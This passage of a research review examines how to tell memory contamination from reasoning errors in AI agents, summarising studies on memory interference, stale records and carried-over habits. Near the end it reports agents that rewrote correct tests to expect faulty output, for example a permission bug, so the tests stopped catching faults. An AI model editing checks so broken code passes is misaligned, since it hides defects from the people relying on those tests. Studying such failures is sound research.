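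Research on whether reasoning models admit to using hints has a related problem. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gives models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favours one option, and examines the cases in which the model switches to that option. But models also switched because of randomness or small changes in wording about 1% to 5% of the time, even at the least random output setting. The study therefore used hints that caused more switching, usually 10% to 30%.

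How much this background rate matters depends on the size of the effect. If the switching rate is 30% and the background rate is 1%, the cue explains almost every switch, but if the rates are 10% and 5%, it might explain only half. Similarly, if only 24 of the 300 errors had matched a neighbour, *m* would be 0.08 and *c* about 0.03. Contamination would then account for about 9 errors, and most of the matches would be coincidences.

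### Contaminated runs that also contain a slip

An agent can take the wrong project's rate and then multiply it incorrectly. The result is a residual error, so the formula above misses it. Let *e* be the share of contaminated runs that also contain a reasoning slip. Only a fraction 1 − *e* of the contaminated errors now match:

*m* = *c* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

and therefore

*c* = (*m* − *p*₀) / (1 − *e* − *p*₀)

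If *e* is 0.2 and the other numbers are unchanged, *c* is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. That is 140 errors instead of 111, so an estimate that ignored slips would miss about a fifth of the contamination.

This version assumes that a contaminated run with a slip never gives the counterfactual answer. If it did so at the placebo rate, the estimate would fall only from 140 to 138. A more serious problem is that the evaluator can't observe *e* directly. The evaluator can estimate it from isolated runs in which the agent had the right facts and still went wrong, but this assumes that the agent slips equally often with the wrong facts. That assumption is reasonable if both projects need the same calculation, but less so if Birch's terms lead to harder arithmetic.

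The total number of errors provides a check. If contamination affected 140 of the 1,000 runs, the other 860 should contain about 172 slips at the same rate. Only 160 errors remain, but a gap of 12 is small enough to be chance. An *e* of 0.4 would fail this check badly, because it would give 191 contaminated runs and about 324 slips among the rest, with only 109 errors left.

Neither formula includes mixed matches. To include them, the evaluator counts a wrong answer as a match if it equals any reference that uses at least one of the neighbouring session's facts. The placebo session must then supply the same number of references. When two facts differ, there are three such references, so coincidental matches will be up to three times as common.

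The share *c* should also appear next to the number of contaminated runs. If better arithmetic removed 100 of the 180 errors that didn't match, *m* would rise to 0.60 and *c* from 0.37 to 0.58, but the estimated number of contaminated runs would rise only from 111 to 116.

### When the answer is an estimate

Exact comparison suits a bill but not an estimate, such as how long a project will take, because estimates scatter around the figure that the facts support. The evaluator could assign each estimate to the nearest reference, but this works only if the references are far enough apart. Suppose the two references for a cost estimate are $48 apart and the agent's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20. About 12% of the estimates based on the right facts would then be closer to the counterfactual answer. With a standard deviation of $10, fewer than 1% would be.

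Psychologists who study visual memory have worked on this problem for years. In a typical experiment, people see several coloured objects for a moment and then have to pick the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. Sometimes they pick the colour of a different object, which is called a *swap error*. In 2009, Bays, Catalao and Husain proposed a model that separates swaps from guesses. Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022), in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments*, give its form for one target and one other object:

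*p*(*r*) = (1 − *β* − *g*) × *T*(*r*) + *β* × *N*(*r*) + *g* / 360

Here *r* is the response, in degrees around the colour wheel. *T* is a bell-shaped curve centred on the target's colour, and *N* is a curve of the same width centred on the other object's colour. The last term represents guesses, which are spread evenly over all 360 degrees. A program finds the values of *β*, *g* and the width that best fit all the responses together, and *β* is the estimated swap rate.

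The model estimates how many responses were swaps by counting those near the other object's colour and subtracting the number expected from guessing, which is the continuous form of the placebo correction. It does not classify individual responses as swaps.

The model needs some changes before it can be applied to agents. Prices and hours don't lie on a circle over which guesses could be spread evenly, and an agent that guesses will favour plausible values. The distribution of placebo answers therefore describes guessing better than a uniform distribution does. The bell curve is also wrong for arithmetic mistakes, because a misplaced decimal point changes the answer by a factor of ten. The model suits cases in which the agent is estimating.

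Williams and colleagues object that the estimated swap rate depends on what the researcher assumes about large errors. They fitted two models to the same simulated responses, and both fitted well. The 2009 model, which treats widely scattered responses as guesses, estimated a swap rate of 9%. The other model, which treats them as poor memories of one object or the other, estimated 20%. The models' estimates diverged when memory was weak but not when it was strong.

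The problem remains even without a fixed error curve. *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory* (Bays, 2016) introduced a method that makes fewer assumptions, and estimated that swaps made up more than a third of responses when people had to remember eight items. Williams and colleagues found that this method can even produce negative swap rates if memories of different objects influence each other. An evaluator with numerical estimates should fit more than one model and report the range. If the models disagree as much as these did, the evaluator cannot tell from the data how common contamination is.

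Psychologists also disagree about whether swaps are confusions. Someone who has forgotten the target's colour might knowingly report another colour they remember, which would make the apparent swap a guess. *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory* (Tabi, Husain and Manohar, 2026) describes earlier results that support this explanation for some responses. Wrong colours reported with little confidence were equally likely to come from any of the other objects, but those reported confidently usually came from the object most similar to the target on the feature used as the cue, as would be expected from a real confusion.

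McMaster and colleagues found evidence against the guessing explanation. They asked people to report an ellipse's position when given its angle, and made the angles harder to remember by using rounder ellipses. Swaps became more common, and a simulation based on people's errors in reporting the angles predicted how often they occurred. Confusion about which ellipse the question referred to was enough to explain the swaps, without deliberate guessing.

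Tabi and colleagues had people report the colour and position of all three objects they had seen. In some errors, two objects traded colours. In others, one object's colour replaced another's, which had been forgotten, but not the reverse. An agent can be tested in a similar way by asking it about both projects. If it gives each project the other's terms, the contamination probably came from mixing up their labels. If it gives Birch's terms for both, the contamination may have begun with the agent forgetting Alder's terms and using Birch's instead.

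Even a genuine swap doesn't show which stage of memory failed. *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, a 2024 study of two monkeys, found that the errors happened when the animals selected an item from memory. Neither monkey showed signs of failing to store an item or forgetting one. An agent can likewise store both projects correctly and still use the wrong one.

### Repeated runs and several neighbours

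Because agents vary from run to run, an evaluator should ask each question several times and report how often each outcome occurs, such as four neighbour matches in ten runs. The evaluator also has to decide whether to rebuild the memory for each run. Reusing the same stored memory shows how much retrieval and reasoning vary. Rebuilding it from the original conversations also shows how much memory writing varies.

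A single error in writing to memory can produce many matches. If the memory system stored Birch's discount under Alder's name, every run that relies on that record will probably give the same wrong answer, so ten such matches are evidence of one bad record rather than ten separate confusions.

If one neighbouring session matches an unrelated error 5% of the time and the coincidences are independent, at least one of five neighbours will match with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The evaluator should therefore compare each error with five placebo sessions instead of one. If 120 of the 300 errors matched at least one of the five real neighbours, the first formula would give a *c* of about 0.22, or 67 contaminated errors, compared with 111 when the same number matched a single neighbour.

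A scoring program should record which neighbouring session each answer matches, because this can help to separate confusion from coincidence. Coincidental matches should be spread across the neighbours about as placebo matches are, while confusions should favour certain sessions, such as the most similar or most recent. In his study of visual memory, Bays found that when people were cued with a location, they most often reported the item closest to it. An answer that matches two sessions should count once in the total and as a tie in the breakdown by session.

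More neighbours can also increase the errors that match none of them. *Forgetting What Was Where*, a 2012 study, tested whether people could put objects back where they had seen them. As the number of objects rose from two to five, the share placed where another object had been rose from 2% to 14%, more than chance predicted, while the share placed somewhere else entirely rose from 12% to 34%. An evaluator who counted only the swaps would have missed most of the errors.

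### Confidence intervals grouped by session

If the 300 errors were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for *m* would run from 0.34 to 0.46. With *p*₀ fixed at 0.05, the estimate of 111 contaminated errors would then have a range of 93 to 128.

But errors from the same pair of sessions are not independent, because they share facts, wording and often stored records. Suppose the 300 errors come from 30 pairs of sessions, with ten errors each, and the correlation between errors in the same pair is 0.5. A standard formula for grouped data divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 errors then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 70 to 150 contaminated errors.

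The evaluator can use a cluster bootstrap to find a confidence interval for *c* without knowing the correlation. A computer draws 30 pairs at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs that belong to each. It then recalculates *m*, *p*₀ and *c*. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting values of *c* is the confidence interval.

All questions that share a session must be in the same group. Questions about Alder with Birch as the neighbour belong with questions about Birch with Alder as the neighbour. If Birch is also the neighbour for a third project, that project's questions belong in the group too. A benchmark that uses the same neighbour throughout would have only one group, which is too few to compute this kind of interval. For the same number of runs, new pairs of sessions therefore usually give a more precise estimate than more questions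 about existing pairs.

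## What experiments that track the rival answer have found

In eight studies, outdated or misplaced information points to particular wrong answers, and the researchers counted how often models gave those answers. None of the studies computes a counterfactual answer from a neighbouring session in the full sense.

The studies differ in how much of an agent's memory they test. Four put all the material into one context window, so nothing carries over between sessions. Three others give the agent records that the researchers prepared in advance, as if from earlier sessions. Only one, MemProbe, feeds a series of sessions to functioning memory systems, which must select what to store.

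### Values that change many times

In the simplest tests, a value changes repeatedly and the model must give the latest one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: Basquiat". The stream covered up to 46 categories with 3 to 400 values each, and the entries were shuffled so that no category appeared twice in a row. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in every category. Each older value is a possible rival answer, so a program can trace a wrong answer to its point in the stream.

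When there were few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the current one. With more updates, the errors spread to much older values, and a small but growing share were values that had never appeared. With the most updates, models increasingly invented values, although many errors still came from the first few updates. A test that compares wrong answers only with the previous value would therefore work well when there are few updates but miss most of the confusion when there are many.

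Longer streams are also longer texts, which could explain the decline. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it reported two categories and right less than 5% of the time when it reported 46. Length can't be the whole explanation, although reporting 46 values is also more work than reporting two.

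Instructing the models to forget a category's earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the remaining errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Announcing a new session was also largely ineffective. A fake exchange in which a user asked for the values so far and an assistant answered did help. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. Writing "new session" in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for testing separate sessions.

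*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* compared interference in both directions by giving 39 models the same kind of stream and asking for either the first or the latest value in each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better overall on the first value, but a model's accuracy on one question did little to predict its accuracy on the other. For example, OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 at recalling first values and 35th at recalling the latest.

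The study also sorted about 15,000 errors, including some from 15 further models that had not completed every test.

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Nearly the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| A value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |

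Close to half of the errors contained no value, but few of these were explicit refusals. An explicit refusal appeared in 8.6% of the missing answers to questions about the latest value, and in none of the missing answers to questions about the first value.

Invented values made up under 1% of errors in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* but became common at high loads in Wang and Sun's tests. Part of the reason may be that the former, a 39-model study, discarded any run that gave values for fewer than half of the categories, which could have removed the worst failures. The studies also disagree about which old values appear as wrong answers. At the lightest load, Wang and Sun found mostly values from just before the current one, while the 39-model study found mostly early ones. An evaluator should therefore compare each wrong answer with every old value.

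### Lost or not selected

A model that outputs an old value may have lost the new one, or it may still have the new value but select the wrong one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, looked inside the model to try to distinguish these cases.

An initial test confirmed that old values were the problem. When one variable changed repeatedly, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave 333 wrong answers, of which 331 were old values of that variable and two were other values from the text. The same model was nearly perfect on equally long texts in which the variable didn't change.

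They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a user's current preference from the model's internal state at the moment the model answered a question about it. When the model gave an old preference, the probe still assigned an average probability of 85% to the current one. With shuffled labels, the figure was 6% or less. The model's internal state still contained the current preference, although a probe's success doesn't prove that the model was using it.

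Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the answer. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one corrected 678 of 711 old-value errors in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. This suggests that in most of these errors, the model still had the right value but selected the wrong one. The method isn't a practical fix for most agents, because the program that shifts the attention must already know which value is current.

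Newer models can do the simple version of the task. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still make errors on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs, each with 2,048 transfers among 16 slots, and asked what a given slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, and another nine of Opus's runs reached the output limit. Both were right on all 40 when given the final state instead of the history.

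In these logs, an old value is weaker evidence of a memory error, because a model that overlooks one transfer may report what the slot held before that transfer. The same answer can come from a mistake in following the history or from relying on outdated information. The perfect scores on the final states show only that the models could read a state that had already been worked out for them.

Question format also affects what an evaluator can learn. On an existing benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate on multiple-choice and open questions. But 82.1% of its wrong answers to open questions were old preferences, compared with 29.4% of its wrong multiple-choice answers. An evaluator who wants to know where errors come from should therefore use open questions.

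### Two clients with opposite goals

Contamination between users involves information that was never right for the current user, rather than information that is out of date. Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model that advised two clients in 20 business scenarios. In one, client A wants cash available at short notice and client B wants long-term growth. The clients take turns in a single conversation, and the model then chooses for one of them between three options, which serve that client's goal, the other client's goal or a mixture of both.

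The researchers counted only the 150 decisions that the model got right when the other client was absent. With both clients in the conversation, the model departed from the current client's goal in 33 of them (22.0%). It chose the other client's goal in 17 decisions (11.3% of the 150) and the mixture in the other 16.

The model had made all of these decisions correctly on its own, so the added conversation must have caused the errors. But the choices alone don't show that the other client's goal was responsible. Both wrong options serve that goal at least in part, so the test has no equivalent of a residual error, and any mistake looks like contamination. The model split its errors about evenly between the wrong options, as it would have if it had chosen between them at random. A placebo client, with a goal that none of the options served, would have shown how often adding a second client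 causes errors whatever its goal.

Gupta and colleagues have better evidence from inside the model. A model stores intermediate results for each piece of text it reads (the KV cache) so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The researchers set some of the stored results for the other client's stated goal to zero and repeated the decision. In a larger set of 640 decisions, 166 had not followed the current client's goal. The change corrected 23 of these and made no correct decision wrong. Removing the same amount of the other client's text that did not state a goal changed the model's preferences less. The other client's goal therefore caused at least some of the errors, though the intervention left most of them uncorrected.

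It remains unclear what went wrong in those cases. The researchers say the model may have attached a goal to the wrong client, looked up the wrong goal, or tracked both goals correctly but still let the wrong one influence the decision. Only the last resembles a reasoning failure, but all three would produce the same choice. The KV cache itself did not cause the error, since the model also chose the other client's goal when it reprocessed the whole conversation from text.

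### Inherited memories that are out of date

In the next two studies, the agent starts with records that appear to come from earlier work. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave agents six one-line memories about a company's efforts to grow. One warned that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company must not use it again. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn this warning. The agent could look up the sources of only two memories, so it would learn of the withdrawal only if it chose to look up the warning.

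A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting. The agent had five possible actions, and choosing the discount was scored as consistent with the newer record. Anything else was scored as consistent with the outdated memory.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI followed the outdated memory in 77.3% of 150 runs. The figure was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first set of runs, all 32 agents that looked up the right source chose the discount, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show the agent the right source, 145 of 150 chose the discount. In a later repeat, forcing the agent to read an irrelevant source made little difference.

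The models reasoned well from the newer record once they saw it, so their mistake was in choosing what to check. They looked up the source of the discount memory in only about 20% of runs, compared with 67% when the memory left out the warning. A firm rule apparently looked less in need of checking. One could call this a reasoning error, since deciding what to check is also a judgement, but the fix was different from the one for bad arithmetic. In a version with three warnings, only one of them outdated, a one-sentence instruction to check memories that state limits raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

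Four of the five actions count as following the outdated memory, so an agent that rejects the discount for some other reason receives the same score as one that followed the memory. When Nakayashiki tested ten more models, one, Llama 4 Maverick, often chose the discount without looking up the source, whether or not the newer record existed. Choosing the discount counts as following the newer record, so the score also can't distinguish a model that used that record from one that ignored the old rule.

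These memories were lines in a prompt that no memory system wrote or searched, so the study shows how agents treat inherited notes but not how often real notes go out of date.

### One set of answers, two answer keys

A wrong answer can also come from misunderstanding the question. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) tested this by scoring the same answers against two answer keys. In its task, a program has been translated from one programming language to another, and a check has confirmed that 96 behaviours of the translation match the original. A new version of the original then arrives with some values changed and a few parts missing, and an agent in a fresh session must decide which of the 96 results it can still rely on.

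The correct key lists only the 14 to 18 behaviours, out of 96, that depend on something that changed or went missing. The second key lists all 81 to 91 behaviours that use a file in which anything changed. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the agent's flagged behaviours that are on the key with the share of the key that the agent flagged.

Two of the 42 sessions scored above 0.95 on the second key but only 0.270 and 0.286 on the correct one. Hsu and colleagues conclude that these sessions correctly answered a coarser question, about files instead of values. But an agent that simply flagged all 96 behaviours would also score 0.96 on a second key with 88 entries, and 0.270 or 0.286 on a correct key with 15 or 16 entries. Because the second key covers so many of the behaviours, matching it is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

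A change in the instructions gives clearer evidence that agents misunderstood the question. An early version of the instructions asked which behaviours were affected by a change in something they depended on, which could mean a value or a whole file. When Hsu and colleagues specified values, the median score of agents using their memory system rose from 0.67 to 1.000, with the same model and memory. Errors on a memory test can therefore come from the wording of the question rather than from memory or reasoning.

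An accident in the same study produced something much closer to a counterfactual answer. The researchers had left compiled files in the workspace, and these preserved an even older version of the original program. An agent that compared the new version with this one would catch every real change but also flag changes from an earlier update. They calculated that only 55% to 60% of its flags would be right. In the two sessions that used the files, 53% and 56% of the flags were right. This match is more convincing than the one with the file-level key, because flagging everything would not produce it.

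The study also separates the value of memory from the ability to reason without it. Agents worked with no notes, with written notes saying that each behaviour had passed, or with EA-Graph, which records the exact content each check relied on and detects when it changes. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the median scores were 0.286, 0.270 and 1.000, respectively. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, they were 1.000, 0.971 and 1.000, because Sonnet could usually work out what had changed by comparing the new version with the translated program. A failure that looks like missing memory in one model may therefore not occur in a model that can reconstruct the missing facts.

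One Haiku session went wrong even with EA-Graph. The memory returned exactly the right list, but the agent reasoned its way to rejecting most of it and reported only 22% of the behaviours it should have. The researchers could identify this as a clear reasoning failure because they had logged what the memory returned.

These sessions started fresh, with only saved files linking them to earlier work. But both kinds of notes were complete and correct at the start, so the study tests how agents use records rather than how well they write them.

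### Errors before and after retrieval

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) added a search step in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*. They built a store of memories for each of 50 travel-planning scenarios in which a traveller's preference had changed. They then added up to eight memories to each store, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. The added memories were neutral, were unrelated to the question, repeated the old preference, or gave other values for the same preference. A search picked three memories, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from those.

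Before any additions, the agent adopted the new preference in 84% of scenarios. The table shows the percentage after eight additions, for keyword search and for search that compares meanings.

| Added memories | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 82% | 66% |
| Repetitions of the old preference | 50% | 38% |
| Other values for the same preference | 34% | 40% |

The content of the extra memories mattered more than their number, especially for keyword search. This further supports choosing a neighbouring session that has its own value for each fact.

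When the additions gave other values for the same preference, keyword search found the right memory in only 17 of 50 scenarios, but the model answered correctly in all 17. Search by meaning found it in 27, and the model answered correctly in 20 of those. The agent that used keyword search therefore failed only at retrieval, while the agent that searched by meaning also had trouble using what it found. This division is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers counted every answer as wrong if the search had missed the right memory, even if the model guessed correctly.

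Ding and colleagues also separate rival answers from other wrong answers, counting the agent as having adopted a false value only if its answer states that value. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and keyword search, the agent adopted a false value in 2% of cases when the memory containing it was merely recent. This rose to 23% when the memory described the value as a lasting update and 26% when it presented the value as an authoritative correction. Search by meaning gave lower rates but the same pattern. Evaluators comparing two memory systems should therefore keep the wording of the neighbouring facts the same for both.

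### Failure to update and loss of the older fact

Psychologists have long studied interference between memories by teaching people word pairs. Someone first learns that "table" goes with "river" and later that it goes with "candle". If they answer "river" when asked for the latest partner, the older memory has interfered with the newer one. If they answer "candle" when asked for the first partner, the newer memory has displaced the older one. A test needs both kinds of question to detect both problems, because a person who forgot every old pair could still answer all the questions about the latest ones.

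*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) applied this design to six memory systems. Its test, MemProbe, has 56 episodes made up of 1,246 sessions, covering facts such as a user's gym, a project's owner or a software setting. Some episodes contain a genuine change, while others contain only a rumour, an outdated tool result or a similar fact about someone else, which the system should not treat as a change. Each system received the sessions one at a time and selected what to keep. Gemini 3 Flash then answered questions using what the system supplied.

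Graphiti and LangMem, two of the systems, had similar overall accuracy, at 62.5% and 65.2%. But on questions about the previous value, Graphiti was right 96.4% of the time and LangMem 67.9%. On questions about the current value, Graphiti was right 66.1% of the time and LangMem 80.4%. Graphiti tended to retain old facts but have trouble with updates, while LangMem handled updates better but lost some old facts. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap on previous-value questions runs from 9 to 48 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that Graphiti did better on them, but much less clear by how much.

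LangMem needs to preserve more of what it replaces, while Graphiti needs to make clearer which value is current. An evaluator who saw only the overall scores might miss this difference and recommend the same improvement for both systems.

MemProbe's summary scores are less specific than its individual questions. Mem0, another of the systems, had an "update error" of 71.4%. This figure includes every wrong answer in the episodes with a genuine change, even to questions about who reported it, so it doesn't show how often Mem0 gave the old value.

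Ding and Wu examined one group of errors by hand, the wrong answers about where a piece of information had come from, and checked whether the memory passed to Gemini contained the source. For Mem0, the source was missing in 20 errors and present in 7. For A-MEM, the most accurate system, it was missing in 2 and present in 6. Across all six systems, the source was present in 6 to 9 errors and missing in 1 to 20. Most of the difference between the systems therefore came from the memory and not from the model that read it.

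Ding and Wu call the missing sources storage losses, but they looked only at what each system retrieved. A source could have been stored but not returned by the search. The count separates errors made before Gemini answered from errors Gemini made in answering, but it doesn't show whether the earlier errors occurred in writing to the store or in retrieval.

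## When a match or a non-match misleads

An evaluator who diagnoses errors from two reference answers infers that a wrong answer came from contamination if it matches the neighbouring session's answer, and from bad reasoning if it matches neither reference. The second inference is much weaker, because it holds only after the evaluator has ruled out every kind of memory error.

### When a match is not contamination

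A match is evidence of contamination only if the agent was unlikely to reach the counterfactual answer in another way and the neighbouring session's facts did not apply to the question.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which can break the first condition. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got multiple-choice questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, as do models from the same company. Agreement should be lower on a bill, which can be wrong in far more ways than the few options these tests offered. But wrong answers will still cluster on a few values, and placebo sessions won't show that the neighbour's answer is one of them. Suppose one slip accounts for 30% of the errors on a question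 and happens to give the neighbour's answer. Placebo answers might match only 1% of the errors because they fall on many other values, and the correction would then leave almost all of the false matches in place.

A better check is to count how often the agent answers $912 in isolated runs. If it does so regularly, Birch is a bad neighbour for that question.

Knowledge from training can also produce a false match. In one case from Tran and colleagues, a small Llama model had coding examples in memory that used the function gradio.Image(). When the wording of a new question favoured what the model had learned in training, it wrote gradio.inputs.Image() instead. If a neighbouring project had used that function, the answer would have counted as a neighbour match, even though the model had never seen the project. The model's confidence would not have revealed the mistake. In a similar pair of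 cases, it was 0.96 both when the model used the function from memory and when it used the one from training. Invented values avoid this problem, but a test that needs a real software library can't use them. For such a test, isolated runs can still measure how often training produces a false match.

Sometimes the question supplies the counterfactual answer. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of conversations in which a user's circumstances change. A program replays a script of events to get the correct answer. It gets an outdated answer by applying simple faulty rules to the same script, such as trusting whichever value comes up most often. In one conversation, the user's rule is to leave a quarterly bonus in a checking account if it is under $1,900 and put it into retirement savings if it is over $6,200. An earlier bonus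 was $7,017 and the latest is $1,517. The user then asks to confirm that this bonus will go into retirement savings "like last time". An agent with no memory could agree, and its answer would match the outdated reference. Running the agent on the question without any of the conversation sessions would reveal this, and the evaluator could then reword the question.

The second condition fails when the fact in the neighbouring session is a legitimate default. Suppose Alder's session gives an hourly rate but no discount, and in Birch's session a manager mentions that the standard discount is 20%. An agent that takes 20% off Alder's bill has applied company policy, but the scoring program would count a partial match with Birch. The evaluator can prevent this by specifying in the text whom each fact covers and having a reader who sees both sessions confirm the correct answer. With real conversations,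 where people often leave the scope unstated, no choice of references solves the problem, and the evaluator has to drop the question.

### When a non-match is not a reasoning failure

A residual error shows a reasoning failure only if the agent had the right facts and used no others. The table lists six ways this condition can fail for a question about the cost of 12 hours on Alder, where the correct answer is $864. All six involve a memory error, and none produces Birch's $912.

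| What went wrong | Answer | Change that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forgot Alder's discount | $960 | Add a reference for the forgotten fact |
| It used the terms of a third project ($70 an hour, 5% off) | $798 | Compute a reference for every session in the history |
| It applied both projects' discounts, one after the other | $691.20 | Add references for combined facts |
| It averaged the two rates and the two discounts | $892.50 | Add references for averages |
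| It used Birch's terms but took off $20 instead of 20% | $1,120 | Estimate how often contaminated runs contain slips |
| It used a rate of $85 that the memory system had invented | $918 | Compute a reference from the stored record |

The placebo sessions need the same added references, but some gaps will remain. An agent that has lost a fact may guess a value that nobody could have listed, and an agent that uses one memory for many users may draw on sessions the evaluator can't see. If the two references coincide, a contaminated answer still counts as correct.

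Forgetting can make a memory system look resistant to outdated facts. Fan and colleagues counted how often several memory systems led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to give the outdated answer. LightMem did so on 14.9% of 322 questions, compared with 49.1% for StateMem, the researchers' own system. But answers with LightMem were correct only 1.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for StateMem. With LightMem, 270 of the 322 responses matched none of the plausible answers on the evaluator's list, and 48 of the 52 that did match were outdated. LightMem's rate of outdated answers was low because it rarely supplied anything usable, so an evaluator who read the 270 as reasoning failures would have blamed the wrong component. The share of outdated answers among those that match any reference (92% for LightMem, 55% for StateMem) is a fairer comparison.

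Invented records are harder to spot because they match no session. A model that turns conversations into stored facts sometimes makes one up, and later answers build on it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a check meant to keep such facts out of memory. On two benchmarks of real conversations, the check cut this contamination by 31.8% and 26.6%, so most of it remained. An evaluator who can read the stored records can run the task's function on them. If the result equals the agent's wrong answer, the agent probably calculated correctly from a bad record.

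Other memory errors occur when an agent retrieves the wrong kind of record. An agent's memory can hold events, general facts and procedures. *MemGuard* (2026) attributes 55.6% of the factual errors it analysed to searches that mixed these kinds, so that unsuitable records overshadowed the correct evidence. A record of a meeting or a procedure often contains no rival value for the function to use, so these errors tend to be counted in the residual.

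### Habits instead of facts

An agent can carry over a method from earlier problems even when it uses all the right numbers. Tran and colleagues gave their model worked arithmetic problems in which "Tuesday" always went with doubling a total. A new problem kept that wording but told the model to skip the doubling and report only the combined total, which was 61. The model answered 122, although it also recognised in its response that the correct answer was 61.

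The numbers in the earlier problems would not produce 122. To catch this error, the evaluator has to apply the old method to the new numbers, so the function needs the method as a separate input. The same approach would work for another case, in which the earlier problems used the word "arriving" when the task was to calculate the minutes left, but the new problem asked for the travel time. The model found the correct answer, 8, then calculated the minutes left and answered 17.

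A match with an old method can still be a coincidence. In a third case, the model got the correct answer, 10, and then multiplied by 12 because the problem involved dozens of scones. A model with no memory might confuse units in the same way. The evidence that memory caused the doubling is stronger. On another version of the Tuesday problem, the model correctly answered 50 with one to eight remembered examples, but answered 100 with 12 or more.

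Tran and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot identify false memories from answers alone, because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. But they labelled their own arithmetic cases by checking the final answers and the operations behind them. An evaluator who knows which habit to look for can therefore identify a false memory from the answers. They also tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

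Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, found similar problems in larger models. Most of the 1,050 conversations they wrote establish a habit and then ask a question that the habit doesn't fit. Gemini 3 Flash and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered with no memory, the full conversation, or one of four memory systems. Both models did worse on average with every form of memory than with none. Gemini's score fell from 85.2% to between 54.7% and 71.2%, and Qwen's from 81.8% to between 62.9% and 71.0%. The researchers made sure that each question was answerable without the conversation, which left memory little room to help, so these results don't show that memory is harmful in general.

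The scores also reflect more than correctness, because Wang and colleagues averaged a judge model's grades for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. On a set of questions that follow a change of task, the average fell from 92.3% to 31.1%, while correctness fell from 96.9% to 45.3%.

A counterfactual answer would catch some of these habits but not others.

- *A format.* The conversation first requires a strict XML format for a production system. The user then wants a battery voltage as a plain number for a quick check, but the model wraps 11.84 in XML. A program can produce the XML version in advance and recognise it.
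- *A restricted method.* The conversation contains puzzles in which the model reaches 24 by basic arithmetic. The next puzzle, with the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, needs a factorial (4! = 24). Basic arithmetic can't solve it, so the old habit gives no answer to compare, and any wrong equation becomes a residual error. The evaluator can check which operations the model tried instead.
- *A warning.* The conversation mentions a child with a rare disorder that makes epinephrine dangerous. The question concerns a different, healthy child who needs epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction, but the model won't recommend it. This matches the advice for the first child.

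In the epinephrine case, the match would identify only part of the cause. The user had also abused the assistant for recommending the drug to the first child. When Wang and colleagues removed the abuse from questions of this type but kept the medical facts, Gemini's correctness score rose from 66.4% to 91.1%, close to the 92.3% it reached without memory. The first child's condition was in memory with and without the abuse, so that fact alone did not cause most of the errors. The evaluator had to change the conversation and run the model again to find this, because a reference answer could not have revealed it.

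Coding habits can have more predictable effects. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten maintenance jobs in which the code was right and the proper repair was to update an out-of-date test. The agents kept notes as they worked. They then received 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. In 82.3% of runs with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3.2% of runs without memory.

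An agent that applies the old repair to a new case rewrites the test to expect the faulty output. Across five Claude models, 79% of the tests that no longer caught a fault had exactly this change, so an evaluator could have computed most of the bad edits in advance. In another 20%, the agent had changed the test's input so that it avoided the fault. Comparing the agent's edit with a single predicted file would miss these, but running the edited test against the broken code catches both kinds.

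### Notes that shift a judgement

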